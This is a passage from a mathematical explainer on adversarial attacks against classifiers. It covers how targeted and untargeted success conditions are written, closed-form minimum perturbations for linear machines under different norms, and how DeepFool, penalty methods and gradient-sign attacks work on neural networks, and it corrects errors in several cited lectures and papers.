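Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, state the condition in this form and also require x to belong to a set of valid inputs. They assume that the original decision is unique, so that v_y(x0) is below 0. If y tied with another class at x0, a perturbation of size 0 would meet the condition.

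*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), which introduced an untargeted attack of that name, instead requires that some class k score at least as high as the original class. Taken literally, this allows k to be the original class, so r = 0 would always be a solution. The paper's formula for the solution excludes that class.

The score gap therefore expresses both goals, with the sign reversed and a different class in the subscript. The table below gives the gaps at five inputs in the example.

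| Input | Scores | v_1 | v_2 | v_3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, −3, −3 | −3 | 3 | 3 | class 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0, 0, −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | classes 1 and 2 tie |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 0, 1.5, 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | class 2 |
| (1, 2) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | all three tie |
| (0, 4) | 0, −3, 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | class 3 |

An untargeted attack starting from (0, 0) succeeds at every input in the table except the first, because v_1 is at least 0 at all the others. An attack aimed at class 3 succeeds only at the last two. When there is no tie, exactly one class has a negative gap, and the classifier outputs that class.

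*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses this to run one decision-based attack for both goals. It defines a function S that equals v_y in the untargeted case and −v_t in the targeted case, and an input succeeds if S is above 0. The attacker cannot see the value of S but can learn whether it is positive by querying the classifier, and the attack uses only that information.

### "And" against "or"

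The targeted condition requires all of its inequalities to hold, because the discriminant value for t must at least equal the value for every other class. Only one inequality has to hold in the untargeted condition, since any class other than the original will do.

In a linear machine, each inequality describes the half-space on one side of a pairwise boundary. Joining the inequalities with "and" gives the intersection of the half-spaces, which is always convex, while joining them with "or" gives the union, which usually is not. The untargeted condition in the example is a ≥ 1 or a + b ≥ 3. Both (1, 0) and (0, 3) satisfy it, but at their midpoint, (0.5, 1.5), the scores are 0, −1.5 and −1, so the classifier still outputs class 1. The union is convex only if one rival's half-space contains all the others, as is always the case with two classes.

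A rival's half-space can be larger than its target set. The point (1.5, 1.5) satisfies a + b ≥ 3 because class 3's score there equals class 1's, but class 2 has the highest score. An untargeted attack needs only some class to score above y, so comparing each rival with y alone is enough. Comparing t with y alone is not enough for a targeted attack, because t must also outscore the other classes.

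Chan concludes from the difference in convexity that targeted attacks are easier to analyse. They are easier in one respect, because a point in a convex set that is closer to x0 than its neighbours is also the closest overall. But the untargeted set of a linear machine is a union of only K − 1 half-spaces. An attacker can find the nearest point in each with a short formula and keep the closest, which is arguably less work than handling all the inequalities of a targeted attack together.

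Chan correctly concludes that the complement of the target set is not convex, but the accompanying formula contains a slip. Chan combines the target set's inequalities as Aᵀx ≤ b and writes the complement as Aᵀx > b. Read row by row, Aᵀx > b requires every inequality to fail, but an input is outside the target set if even one fails. For class 3, the complement is "a + b < 3 or b < 2a". Replacing "or" with "and", as the formula does, gives a wedge, which is convex.

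### A minimum in place of a maximum

The same mistake, applied to the region of the original class, gives a wrong definition of an untargeted attack. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 34 Min-Distance Attacks*, writes the untargeted set as

g_y(x) − min{g_j(x) : j ≠ y} ≤ 0

This compares y with its weakest rival, so it requires the original class to score no higher than any other. The caption of the accompanying drawing allows the attack to end anywhere outside the original class, so the error is only in the formula. The slip is easy to make because a correct version also uses a minimum, taken over differences: min{g_y(x) − g_j(x) : j ≠ y} ≤ 0. Taking g_y(x) out of the braces leaves the minimum of the negative scores, which is minus the *maximum* of the scores.

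With two classes there is only one rival, so the minimum and the maximum are the same. With three, the difference can be large. In the example, the formula with the minimum requires the attacker to push class 1 into last place, which takes a perturbation of size 3/√2 (about 2.12) instead of 1. An evaluator who used this wrong formula would overestimate the classifier's robustness by a factor of more than two. On a task with 1,000 classes, the formula would still require the attacker to push the original class into last place.

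The formula with the minimum can even be impossible to satisfy. Let the input be a single number a, and let the scores of classes 1, 2 and 3 be 0, a − 1 and −a − 1. Class 1 has the highest score when a is between −1 and 1, so an untargeted attack succeeds by moving a past either end, but the formula requires both a ≥ 1 and a ≤ −1.

### Ties and strict inequalities

All the conditions so far count a tie as a success. Chen and colleagues require S to be strictly positive, so their minimisation problem has no exact solution. In the example, (1.1, 0), (1.01, 0) and (1.001, 0) are all successes, but (1, 0) is not. With ≥ and continuous scores, the success set includes its boundary, so if the set is not empty, it has a point nearest to x0.

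The search for the smallest perturbation always leads to a tie, because if an input were well inside the target set, the attacker could move it a little back towards x0 and still succeed. By contrast, ties can have probability zero when inputs are random. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proves this for a system that turns random points into prompts by choosing tokens. Leaving aside tokens that tie everywhere, the points at which two tokens tie form at most a hyperplane, and a point drawn from a normal distribution has zero probability of landing on it.

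Real programs have to break that tie. The argmax function in NumPy, a numerical library, returns the first of the tied classes. At (1, 0) that is class 1, so the supposedly successful input fails.

The usual remedy, which Chan advises, is to find the point where the classes tie and move slightly past it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply their final perturbation by 1.02 because their search often ends on the boundary. In the example, this turns (1, 0) into (1.02, 0), where class 2 leads by 0.06. In a linear machine, scaling up the perturbation this way always works for an untargeted attack, because moving further from x0 in the same direction goes deeper into the rival class's half-space.

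Stretching the perturbation slightly is less reliable for a targeted attack. The point of class 3 nearest to x0 = (0, 0) is (1, 2), where all three classes tie. Stretching the perturbation by 2% gives (1.02, 2.04), where class 1 scores lower but classes 2 and 3 still tie at 0.06. Stretching it further won't break the tie, because classes 2 and 3 tie everywhere on the line b = 2a, which passes through x0. The attacker has to step in another direction, for example to (1, 2.1). If the starting point is (−1, 0) instead, the nearest point of class 3 is again (1, 2), and a 2% stretch leads to (1.04, 2.04). The scores there are 0, 0.12 and 0.08, so the classifier outputs class 2.

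Chan lists three possible results of moving an input too far: it stays in the target class, enters another class or returns to the original one. In a linear machine, an input moving along a straight path cannot return to its original class, because that class's region is convex. It can return when the scores are curved. For example, the two-class score 2x² + x − 1 puts x = −1.5 in class 1. Increasing x moves the input into class 2 at −1, but increasing it past 0.5 moves it back into class 1.

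### Required margins

Another remedy is to add a margin to the constraint and require v_t(x) ≤ −κ, so that t leads by at least κ. Carlini and Wagner build such a margin into their attack by replacing any gap below −κ with −κ, so increasing the lead beyond κ brings no further benefit. With κ = 1, the nearest acceptable point of class 2 in the example moves from (1, 0) to about (1.33, 0).

The meaning of κ depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying all the scores by 10 does not change the predicted class of any input, but moving to about (1.03, 0) is then enough for a lead of 1. Attacks with the same κ on two different networks may therefore require very different degrees of certainty.

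A margin also helps an attacker who has only estimates of the scores. Chan writes the black-box constraint by replacing each score with an estimate from past queries. Suppose every estimate is within e of the true score. A rival's true score may then be up to e higher than its estimate, and the target's up to e lower, so if t leads every rival by at least 2e in the estimates, it at least ties for first place in the true scores.

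Rounding can undo an attack that succeeds by too small a margin. Ordinary digital images store each brightness value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but most attacks treat brightness as continuous and round at the end. If a and b in the example had to be multiples of 0.3, (1, 0) would round to (0.9, 0), which is in class 1. Carlini and Wagner found that rounding rarely affected earlier attacks that changed pixels by 10% of their range, but that it could spoil their own much smaller changes. When it did, they adjusted one pixel value at a time until the attack worked again, and this repair never failed. Whole-number pixels also remove the theoretical objection to strict inequality. There are only finitely many images of a given size, so if any of them succeeds, one of the successful ones is closest to the original.

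### When the target set is empty

Some classes cannot have the strictly highest score for any input. If scores have no added constants and the weight vector of class t is a weighted average of the other classes' weight vectors, then g_t(x) is the same weighted average of their scores, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) gives an example with four classes and two-dimensional inputs, where the fourth weight vector is inside the triangle formed by the other three.

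Constants complicate the matter. Add a fourth class to the running example with the score

g_4 = (g_1 + g_2 + g_3)/3 + c

Class 4's weight vector is inside the triangle of the others for every c, but its target set depends on c. If c = −1, the set is empty. If c = 0, class 4 ties at (1, 2) and loses everywhere else, so the target set is that single point under the ≥ convention and empty under a strict one. If c = 1, class 4 wins inside a triangle with corners at (1, −1), (0, 3) and (2, 4). Grivas and colleagues point out that bounded regions like this one appear only when the scores include constants. Even though such a region is not empty, a network may never output the class because the values entering its last layer do not range widely enough to reach it.

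To test whether a class can win, Grivas and colleagues write down its K − 1 strict inequalities and use linear programming to look for the largest ball that fits inside all the corresponding half-spaces. They limit each input value to between −100 and 100. If no ball fits, the class cannot win within those limits.

This was too slow to run on every token of a large vocabulary, so they first try a quick search that starts at the weight vector of t. Whenever another class wins, the search reflects the input across the boundary between that class and t. For class 3 in the example, the search starts at (1, 1), where classes 1 and 2 tie for the highest score. Reflecting across the boundary with class 1 gives (2, 2), where class 2 wins, and reflecting that point across the boundary with class 2 gives (0.4, 2.8), where class 3 wins. Finding such a point proves that the target set is not empty. If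 the search fails, the set may still be nonempty, so they run the exact test on that class.

Grivas and colleagues tested 7 language models and 143 translation models, and found tokens that could never get the highest score in 13 of the translation models. These were mostly rare, noisy tokens, so nearly all classes are possible targets in practice. Unless the weight vectors line up in some special way, a class can be unreachable only if the number of classes exceeds the number of inputs to the last layer by at least two. Translation models often meet this condition, with about 30,000 tokens and only about 1,000 last-layer inputs, but an image classifier with 1,000 classes and 2,048 last-layer inputs does not.

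If no values entering the last layer can satisfy the inequalities for class t, no change to the pixels can produce t, however large the budget. Even if some values do satisfy them, the earlier layers may be unable to produce those values. More commonly, the target set has points but none of them is an allowed input, as with class 3 when a and b must lie between 0 and 1. For a neural network, proving that no allowed input is in the target set is much harder than checking the last layer.

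## What is the smallest perturbation that works on a linear classifier?

A minimum-norm attack uses the smallest perturbation r that satisfies the attack's inequalities. This perturbation is hard to find for a neural network but can be computed exactly for a linear machine. With two classes, it is given by a short formula, which also solves the untargeted problem for any number of classes. A targeted attack takes more work because the target class's score must match or exceed the scores of all other classes at the same point.

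### Two classes

Let y be the original class and t the only other one. The difference between their scores is linear:

g(x) = g_y(x) − g_t(x) = w · x + w_0, where w = w_y − w_t

It is positive at x0, and the attack succeeds wherever it is 0 or less. Since the smallest successful perturbation ends in a tie and g(x0 + r) = g(x0) + w · r, the problem becomes

minimise ‖r‖, subject to w · r = −g(x0)

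Suppose ‖r‖ is the ℓ2 size. One can split any r into a part parallel to w and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles adds nothing to w · r and only makes r longer, so the best r has no such part. It must be a multiple of w, and the constraint determines which multiple:

r = −g(x0) w / ‖w‖₂², which has size g(x0) / ‖w‖₂

The point x0 + r is the *projection* of x0 onto the boundary, where a perpendicular from x0 meets it. For classes 1 and 2 in the three-class example, g = 3 − 3a and w = (−3, 0). At (0, 0) the score difference is 3, so r = (1, 0) and its size is 3/3 = 1.

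Chan notes that the usual method of setting derivatives to zero fails for the ℓ∞ norm, because a vector's largest absolute entry is not a differentiable function of the vector. Chan's proof instead finds a lower bound on the perturbation's norm and then a perturbation that attains it.

1. If no entry of r is larger than ‖r‖∞, then w · r can't be larger than the sum of the absolute weights times ‖r‖∞. So |w · r| ≤ ‖w‖₁ ‖r‖∞. The constraint fixes the left side at g(x0), which means that ‖r‖∞ is at least g(x0) / ‖w‖₁.
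2. The perturbation r = −(g(x0) / ‖w‖₁) sign(w) has exactly this size and satisfies the constraint. Here sign(w) replaces each positive weight by 1 and each negative weight by −1, so every entry moves by the same amount in whichever direction lowers g.

(One line of Chan's derivation loses a minus sign and would move the input away from the boundary. The final theorem is correct.)

### Dual norms

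The inequality in Step 1 is a case of Hölder's inequality, |w · r| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖r‖_p, which holds whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1. The ℓq norm is then the *dual norm* of ℓp. ℓ2 is its own dual, while ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, use Hölder's inequality to prove the general rule:

ℓp distance from x0 to the boundary = |g_y(x0) − g_t(x0)| / ‖w_y − w_t‖_q

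This distance, unlike the score difference alone, does not depend on the scale of the scores, because multiplying all the scores by 10 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction by 10. If the attacker wants t to lead by a margin κ, the numerator grows by κ.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also give the perturbation that attains this distance, which moves each entry of the input in proportion to |w_i|^(q−1). For ℓ2 the exponent is 1, so an entry with twice the weight moves twice as far. For ℓ∞ the exponent is 0, so all entries with a non-zero weight move equally far. For ℓ1, q is infinite and the formula no longer applies; the best choice is to put the whole change into one entry with the largest absolute weight.

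For example, the point (0, 4) is in class 3, and the boundary between classes 2 and 3 is the line b = 2a. At this point the score difference g_3 − g_2 = b − 2a is 4. The weight difference is (−2, 1). The smallest perturbation that moves the point to this boundary is different under each of the three measures.

| Perturbation | Smallest in | ℓ1 size | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | ℓ1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
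| (1.6, −0.8) | ℓ2 | 2.4 | 1.79 | 1.6 |
| (1.33, −1.33) | ℓ∞ | 2.67 | 1.89 | 1.33 |

If the budget limits how far any single entry may move, the sign direction is the fastest, as the last column shows. Chan says that it is not optimal because the ℓ2 direction is the fastest, which is true when the budget limits ℓ2 distance.

The choice of measure matters much more for images. Suppose a linear classifier takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, the score difference is 10, and each of the 150,528 weight differences is 0.01 or −0.01. The ℓ2 distance to the boundary is about 2.6 and the ℓ1 distance is 1,000. No single pixel has much effect on the score difference, but small changes to all 150,528 values in the right directions add up, so the ℓ∞ distance is only 10/1,505, or about 0.0066. That is less than two steps of brightness in an ordinary digital image.

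### Many classes, any wrong answer

With more than two classes, an untargeted attack on a linear machine only has to reach the nearest of K − 1 half-spaces, so the attacker applies the two-class formula to each rival and keeps the smallest result:

d_any = the smallest value of (g_y(x0) − g_j(x0)) / ‖w_y − w_j‖_q over all j ≠ y

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derive the ℓ2 version of the formula as the distance from x0 to the outside of its decision region. Hein and Andriushchenko prove a lower bound on the perturbation needed to change the output of any classifier with smooth scores. They show that the bound is exact for a linear classifier, which gives the same formula.

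This rule moves x0 to a point z on the nearest pairwise boundary, the one between y and some class j. No third class can score higher than y and j at z. Suppose a class k did. Since k scores lower than y at x0, their scores must be equal somewhere on the straight path from x0 to z, at a point closer to x0 than z is. The boundary with k would then be nearer than the boundary with j, which contradicts the choice of j.

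In the example, the formula gives an ℓ2 distance from (0, 0) of 3/3 = 1 to the boundary with class 2 and 3/√2 ≈ 2.12 to the boundary with class 3. The smallest untargeted perturbation therefore leads to class 2.

### Why the scores alone do not identify the nearest class

Classes with equal scores can lie at different distances, as classes 2 and 3 do from (0, 0). Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, give a lemma for linear classifiers: the class that needs the smallest ℓ2 perturbation is the one with the smallest ratio of score difference to the norm of the weight difference. They use this ranking to choose targets for attacks on neural networks. They describe the score difference as a distance to cover and the norm as the speed at which the attacker covers it. In the example, both classes are 3 points behind class 1, but class 2 is closer because it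 gains 3 points per unit of movement, while class 3 gains √2.

A class with a lower score can even have a nearer boundary. If the constant in g_3 were −2 instead of −3, class 3 would be second at (0, 0) with a score of −2, but its boundary with class 1 would still be 2/√2 (about 1.41) away.

The lemma as printed is wrong because its numerator, (w_i − w_ℓ) · x0, where ℓ is the original class, leaves out the constants. At x0 = (0, 0) the numerator is 0, so the lemma would put every class at distance 0. Even without constants, the printed numerator is negative for every rival, because the original class has the higher score, so taking the smallest ratio could pick the farthest class. Using the full score difference g_ℓ(x0) − g_i(x0) corrects both errors. The attack that Melamed and colleagues build on the lemma already uses full score differences.

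For measures other than ℓ2, the divisor must be the dual norm, and this can change which class is nearest. Suppose g_3 were 2a + 2b − 3. In ℓ2, class 2 would be slightly nearer to (0, 0), at a distance of 1 compared with 1.06 for class 3. In ℓ∞, class 3 would be nearer, at 0.75 compared with 1 for class 2, because raising both a and b by the same amount has the same ℓ∞ size as raising only one of them.

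### One particular wrong answer

In a linear machine, the K − 1 inequalities of a targeted attack define a polyhedron, a region with flat sides, and the smallest perturbation moves x0 to the nearest point in that region. In *Lecture 33.2*, Chan (2020) identifies the ℓ2 version as a *quadratic programme*, which means minimising a quadratic function (here the squared distance) subject to linear inequalities.

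For ℓ1 and ℓ∞, the problem can be written as a *linear programme*, in which both the constraints and the quantity to minimise are linear. Absolute values are not linear, so extra variables replace them. For ℓ∞, one adds a single variable s, requires every entry of r to lie between −s and s, and minimises s. For ℓ1, one adds a variable s_i for each entry r_i, requires r_i to lie between −s_i and s_i, and minimises the sum of the s_i. Standard software solves both programmes.

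With many classes, an attacker can often avoid handling all the inequalities at once by starting with the original class as the only rival and adding others when they get in the way. For class 3 in the example, this takes two rounds:

1. Against class 1 alone, the condition a + b ≥ 3 leads to (1.5, 1.5), where class 2 wins.
2. Adding the condition against class 2, b ≥ 2a, rules that point out and moves the answer to (1, 2), at distance √5, where all three classes tie.

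With more classes, the attacker could likewise stop as soon as no other class scored higher than the target. As the input moves from (1.5, 1.5) to (1, 2) along the line a + b = 3, classes 1 and 3 have equal scores. The perturbation grows longer as class 2's score falls from 1.5 to 0.

To check that no point of class 3 is nearer than (1, 2), multiply the two conditions by 5/3 and 1/3 and add them:

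(5/3)(a + b) + (1/3)(b − 2a) = a + 2b

In class 3, a + b is at least 3 and b − 2a is at least 0, so a + 2b is at least 5. By the two-class formula, the line a + 2b = 5 is 5/√5 = √5 from (0, 0). No point of class 3 is nearer, and (1, 2) is exactly that far away.

The multipliers come from the solution itself. The direction (1, 1) is the fastest way for class 3 to gain on class 1, and (−2, 1) is the fastest way for it to gain on class 2. The smallest perturbation is a mixture of the two:

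(1, 2) = (5/3)(1, 1) + (1/3)(−2, 1)

For a quadratic programme of this kind, a point that satisfies all the inequalities is optimal if we can write the perturbation this way with no negative multipliers and a multiplier of 0 for every rival that t strictly beats. For example, when the target is class 2, the multiplier for class 3 is 0 because class 3 scores 2 less than class 2 at (1, 0).

The multipliers also connect the targeted answer to the two-class formula. Dividing them by their sum, 2, gives weights of 5/6 and 1/6, which define a blended rival with score (5/6)g_1 + (1/6)g_2 = 0.5a − 0.5. Class 3 trails this rival by 2.5 at (0, 0), and the weight difference is (0.5, 1), with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.12. The two-class formula therefore gives 2.5/1.12, or about 2.24, which is the targeted distance. No other blend gives a larger distance, because a class that scores at least as high as every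 rival also scores at least as high as any weighted average of them. Comparing t with y alone is the blend that gives y all the weight.

### The example in three measures

Class 3 requires a to be at most b/2 and a + b to be at least 3, so b must be at least 2. The point (1, 2) meets both conditions and has an ℓ∞ size of 2, so it is again the smallest perturbation that reaches class 3. The nearest point on the boundary with class 1 is again (1.5, 1.5), now at an ℓ∞ distance of 1.5.

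| From (0, 0) to | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| class 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the line where classes 1 and 3 tie | 3 | 2.12 | 1.5 |
| class 3 | 3 | 2.24 | 2 |

The distance to the pairwise boundary underestimates the smallest perturbation that reaches class 3 by about 5% in ℓ2 and 25% in ℓ∞. In ℓ1 the distance is correct, but a perturbation of that size to the boundary may not reach class 3. Every point on the segment from (3, 0) to (0, 3) has an ℓ1 size of 3, but class 3 reaches the top score only on the part from (1, 2) to (0, 3).

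ℓ0 has no dual norm, but the example is simple enough to solve directly. Changing one entry is enough for either target, since (1, 0) reaches class 2 and (0, 3) reaches class 3. Two classes that the other measures separate clearly are therefore equally close in ℓ0.

The error in the pairwise figure can also be infinite. If a fourth class's score is the average of the other three minus 0.9, its target set is empty, but its pairwise boundary with class 1 is about 2.11 from (0, 0) in ℓ2, slightly nearer than the boundary between classes 1 and 3. An attacker who ranked the rivals by the ratio in the lemma of Melamed and colleagues would therefore place this impossible target second, ahead of class 3. The lemma guarantees only the first place in this ranking, and for every other class the ratio is a lower bound on the distance.

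### Does DeepFool's rule apply to a linear machine?

The DeepFool paper shows that, for untargeted attacks, its rule for many classes applies to a linear machine, which picks the class with the highest of K linear scores. The rule finds the nearest pairwise boundary, which gives the exact smallest perturbation. The result is an estimate only on a neural network, where DeepFool repeats the calculation on a series of linear approximations. Chan has remarked that the rule does not apply to a linear machine. The confusion probably comes from the name "one-vs-all", which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use for their scheme. That name usually means a set of separate yes-or-no classifiers, but their formula for the output picks the class with the highest score.

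The remark is correct for targeted attacks. Chan's lecture on minimum-distance attacks treats only two classes and notes that with more classes, the attack must account for the maximum over all rivals. A version of DeepFool's rule that always projected onto the boundary between y and t would, when targeting class 3, stop at (1.5, 1.5), which is in class 2. The original rule moves to the nearest boundary, so the attacker cannot choose a target. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a collection of attack programs, accordingly lists DeepFool as an untargeted attack only.

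### Limits on pixel values

The closed-form solutions do not limit how far each entry can move. In the image example above, the ℓ1 solution changes a single entry by 1,000, but a brightness value can change by at most 1, so a valid attack would have to change at least 1,000 entries.

With such limits, an entry that reaches its limit can contribute no more, so the others have to move further. For two classes and ℓ∞, the best perturbation of size s moves each entry by s in the direction that reduces the score difference, or as far as its limit allows if that is less. The attacker raises s until the total reduction equals the original score difference. If a cannot exceed 0.5 in the three-class example, closing the gap of 3 between classes 1 and 3 requires 0.5 + s = 3, so s = 2.5 and the attack ends at (0.5, 2.5).

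The other measures have similar rules. An ℓ2 attacker changes each entry in proportion to its weight until the entry reaches its limit. An ℓ1 attacker changes the entry with the largest weight as far as its limit allows, then moves to the next largest, while an ℓ0 attacker starts with the entry whose weight times room to change is largest. Hein and Andriushchenko give algorithms for linear scores whose running time grows as d log d for an input with d entries, about as fast as sorting the entries.

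Limits on the perturbation can change which class is nearest. If a can be at most 0.5, class 2 is unreachable because it requires a to be at least 1. Class 3 can still be reached at (0.5, 2.5), where the scores are 0, −1.5 and 0, and the ℓ2 distance is about 2.55. The smallest untargeted perturbation therefore grows from 1 to about 2.55 and leads to class 3 instead of class 2. Clipping the unrestricted answers, (1, 0) and (1, 2), would not find this perturbation, because both clipped versions leave the input in class 1.

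For an untargeted attack, the attacker still solves one problem for each rival class, now with the limits included, and keeps the smallest perturbation. The argument about a third class still holds because the straight path between two valid inputs contains only valid inputs. For a targeted attack, the limits add linear inequalities, so the problem remains a quadratic or linear programme, although it may now have no solution. Limits only remove options, so they can never make an attack easier. If the closed formula gives an untargeted distance greater than the budget η, no valid input within the budget can change the output.

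## How is the constraint handled when the classifier is a neural network?

A neural network has the same target condition as a linear machine, v_t(x) ≤ 0, but its scores curve, so neither the closed formula nor the quadratic programme applies directly. Attackers search for a solution instead, usually following gradients. They pose the search in one of three forms:

| Form | Targeted | Untargeted |
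|---|---|---|
| minimum-norm | minimise ‖r‖, subject to v_t(x0 + r) ≤ 0 | minimise ‖r‖, subject to v_y(x0 + r) ≥ 0 |
| maximum-allowable | minimise v_t(x0 + r), subject to ‖r‖ ≤ η | maximise v_y(x0 + r), subject to ‖r‖ ≤ η |
| regularised | minimise ‖r‖ + λ v_t(x0 + r) | minimise ‖r‖ − λ v_y(x0 + r) |

The positive weight λ sets how much the score gap counts relative to the size of the change. Limits on pixel values apply in all three forms.

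### Are the three forms equivalent?

Chan calls the forms equivalent and says that adjusting the budget and the weight makes them all give the same optimal value. Something close to this holds for the minimum-norm and maximum-allowable forms with any classifier. Let d_t be the size of the smallest perturbation that reaches class t. If d_t is at most the budget η, the nearest successful input lies within the budget, so the lowest gap there is 0 or less. Conversely, if the lowest gap within the budget is 0 or less, the input with that gap reaches class t with a perturbation of size at most η, so d_t is at most η.

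Solving the minimum-norm form therefore shows whether a given budget is enough, and an attacker who can only test budgets can narrow them down to the smallest one that works. The two attacks usually have different solutions, however, and agree only when η equals d_t. With target class 2 and an ℓ2 budget of 2 in the three-class example, the maximum-allowable attack moves (0, 0) to (2, 0), where class 2 leads by 3. The minimum-norm attack stops at (1, 0), where classes 1 and 2 tie.

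The regularised form needs more care. Keep class 2 as the target and leave class 3 out for the moment, so that the gap is 3 − 3a. Moving a distance s straight towards class 2 gives

s + λ(3 − 3s) = 3λ + (1 − 3λ)s

If λ is below 1/3, the best choice is not to move. If λ is above 1/3, every further step improves the objective, so the solution is unbounded. At exactly 1/3, every step length gives the same value. No weight therefore makes (1, 0) the unique solution. This is still true when class 3 is put back. A weight just above 1/3 then moves the input at least as far as (3, 0), where class 3 ties with class 1 as the strongest rival, and above about 0.45 the solution is again unbounded.

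Chan (2020), in *Lecture 35 Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, notes this unboundedness for the ℓ1 norm. It affects every unsquared norm when the gap is linear, including the one in Chan's general definition of the regularised attack. For two classes, Chan's worked solution uses half the squared ℓ2 norm, so each further step adds a larger penalty than the last. In the example, the objective becomes s²/2 + λ(3 − 3s), which is minimised at s = 3λ. A weight of λ = 1/3 therefore puts the solution on the boundary at (1, 0), while λ = 2/3 puts it past the boundary at (2, 0).

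The right weight depends on the target. For class 3 it is 2, the sum of the multipliers 5/3 and 1/3 from the linear solution. A weight of 1/3 would move the input only to (1/3, 1/3). So with a squared norm and a linear machine, the forms match once the attacker has the right weight, which is hard to find without first solving the problem.

When the scores are curved, there may be no weight λ that gives the smallest successful change. Suppose the input is a single number a, with x0 = 0, and the gap is 1 − a up to a = 1 and 5 − 5a beyond it. The smallest successful change leads to a = 1. With half the squared norm, the solution rises to a = 1/3 as λ increases to 1/3, then jumps to a = 5/3. It skips a = 1 because the gap falls so steeply past the boundary that any λ large enough to bring the solution to a = 1 also moves it further. The target set here contains every a from 1 up, so it is convex,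 which shows that a convex target set is not enough to make the uncut form work. The gap has to be convex too, as it is for any target class of a linear machine.

### Cutting the penalty off at zero

The usual fix is to replace v_t with max(v_t, 0), so the attacker gains nothing by going beyond a tie. With target class 2 and half the squared norm, the solution then stays at (1, 0) for every weight of at least 1/3. In the example with the bent gap, every weight of at least 1 gives a = 1. The cut-off also makes the unsquared norm work, since any weight above 1/3 now leads to (1, 0).

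Chan describes this as a soft version of the minimum-norm attack, because missing the target costs a finite amount instead of an infinite one. It can nevertheless be exact. Suppose that at every allowed input outside the target set, the gap is at least c times the distance to the nearest allowed input inside it, for some positive number c. Then with an unsquared norm, any weight above 1/c gives the true smallest perturbation:

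1. Take any allowed input x, and let e be its distance from the target set. The distance from x0 to x is at least d_t − e, or else the route through x would reach the target set in less than d_t.
2. The penalty at x is at least λce, so the objective is at least d_t + (λc − 1)e.
3. The nearest successful input has an objective of exactly d_t. Every input with e above 0 does worse.

The argument does not require a convex target set. Its condition holds for networks built from linear layers and ReLU units, which keep positive values and replace negative ones with 0, provided that pixel values are bounded and some allowed input reaches the target. The scores of such a network consist of finitely many linear pieces, so the gap cannot level off gradually as it approaches zero.

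Other networks can violate the condition. If the gap is (1 − a)² just below a = 1, the unsquared form with a large weight λ has its minimum at a = 1 − 1/(2λ), which is below 1 however large λ is. Carlini and Wagner state without proof that some weight makes the penalised problem match the original one. This is true under the condition above but not for every classifier.

A non-convex target set can make a gradient search fail. Suppose the input is again a single number, x0 is 0, and the gap is 3 + a up to a = 0.2 but then falls to 0 at a = 1. The target set has two pieces, a ≤ −3 and a ≥ 1. At x0 the gap decreases to the left, so a search that follows the gradient moves towards −3 and never reaches the successful input at distance 1. With a budget of 2, it stops at a = −2 and fails, although a = 1 is within the budget. This cannot happen in a convex problem, but for a neural network the risk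 exists in all three forms.

### DeepFool: solving a series of linear problems

DeepFool searches for the smallest untargeted perturbation by treating the network as a linear machine near the current point. It starts at x0 and repeats these steps:

1. Compute all the scores and their gradients at the current point.
2. Apply the untargeted formula for a linear machine, with the gradients as weight vectors, to find the class whose boundary with y is nearest.
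3. Move to the point where that class would tie with y if the scores really were linear.
4. Stop if the classifier's output has changed. Otherwise, return to the first step.

The perturbation is the sum of the moves, increased by 2%. In the curved two-class example, 2x² + x − 1, suppose the search starts at x = −1.5, in class 1. The score there is 2 and its slope is −5, so the first move has length 2/5 and leads to −1.1. The next two lead to about −1.006 and −1.00002. The moves approach the boundary at −1 without crossing it, but the 2% increase puts the input at about −0.99, which is in class 2.

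Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that this is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. They also say that the procedure is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation. Each move is the shortest one from the current point but ignores the distance from x0, so the input can end up farther from x0 than necessary.

DeepFool's perturbations were still small for their time. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, their ℓ2 size averaged about 0.2% of the image's, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. That comparison favours DeepFool, because the gradient sign method aims at a small ℓ∞ size and had to use one budget for all images. The penalty method of Szegedy and colleagues is a fairer comparison. On one network for handwritten digits, DeepFool's perturbations were a fifth smaller, and each took about 0.1 seconds to compute instead of more than 4.

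*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) addresses the detours by biasing each step towards the original input. Without the bias, the method is an improved version of DeepFool, and it gave worse results with the same number of restarts on a digit classifier trained to resist attacks.

A targeted version would have to linearise the difference between every rival and t, then solve the quadratic programme for the resulting linear machine.

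### The gradient sign step and projected gradient descent

In the maximum-allowable form, the attacker has a fixed budget and wants the best use of it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) proposes a single step, the fast gradient sign method. The paper's hypothesis is that neural networks are too nearly linear to resist an attack designed for a linear model. The method replaces J, the quantity that the attacker wants to raise, by its linear approximation at x0. The best r with an ℓ∞ size of at most η then moves every entry by η in the direction that raises J:

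r = η sign(∇J(x0))

With an ℓ2 budget, the best step is instead η∇J(x0)/‖∇J(x0)‖₂. (One of Chan's slides gives the ℓ∞ solution with the wrong sign, but the theorem that follows is correct.) In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), an untargeted attack adds the step to raise the loss for the original label, and a targeted attack subtracts it to lower the loss for the target label. The loss is usually the one used to train the network, but the score gap can be used instead.

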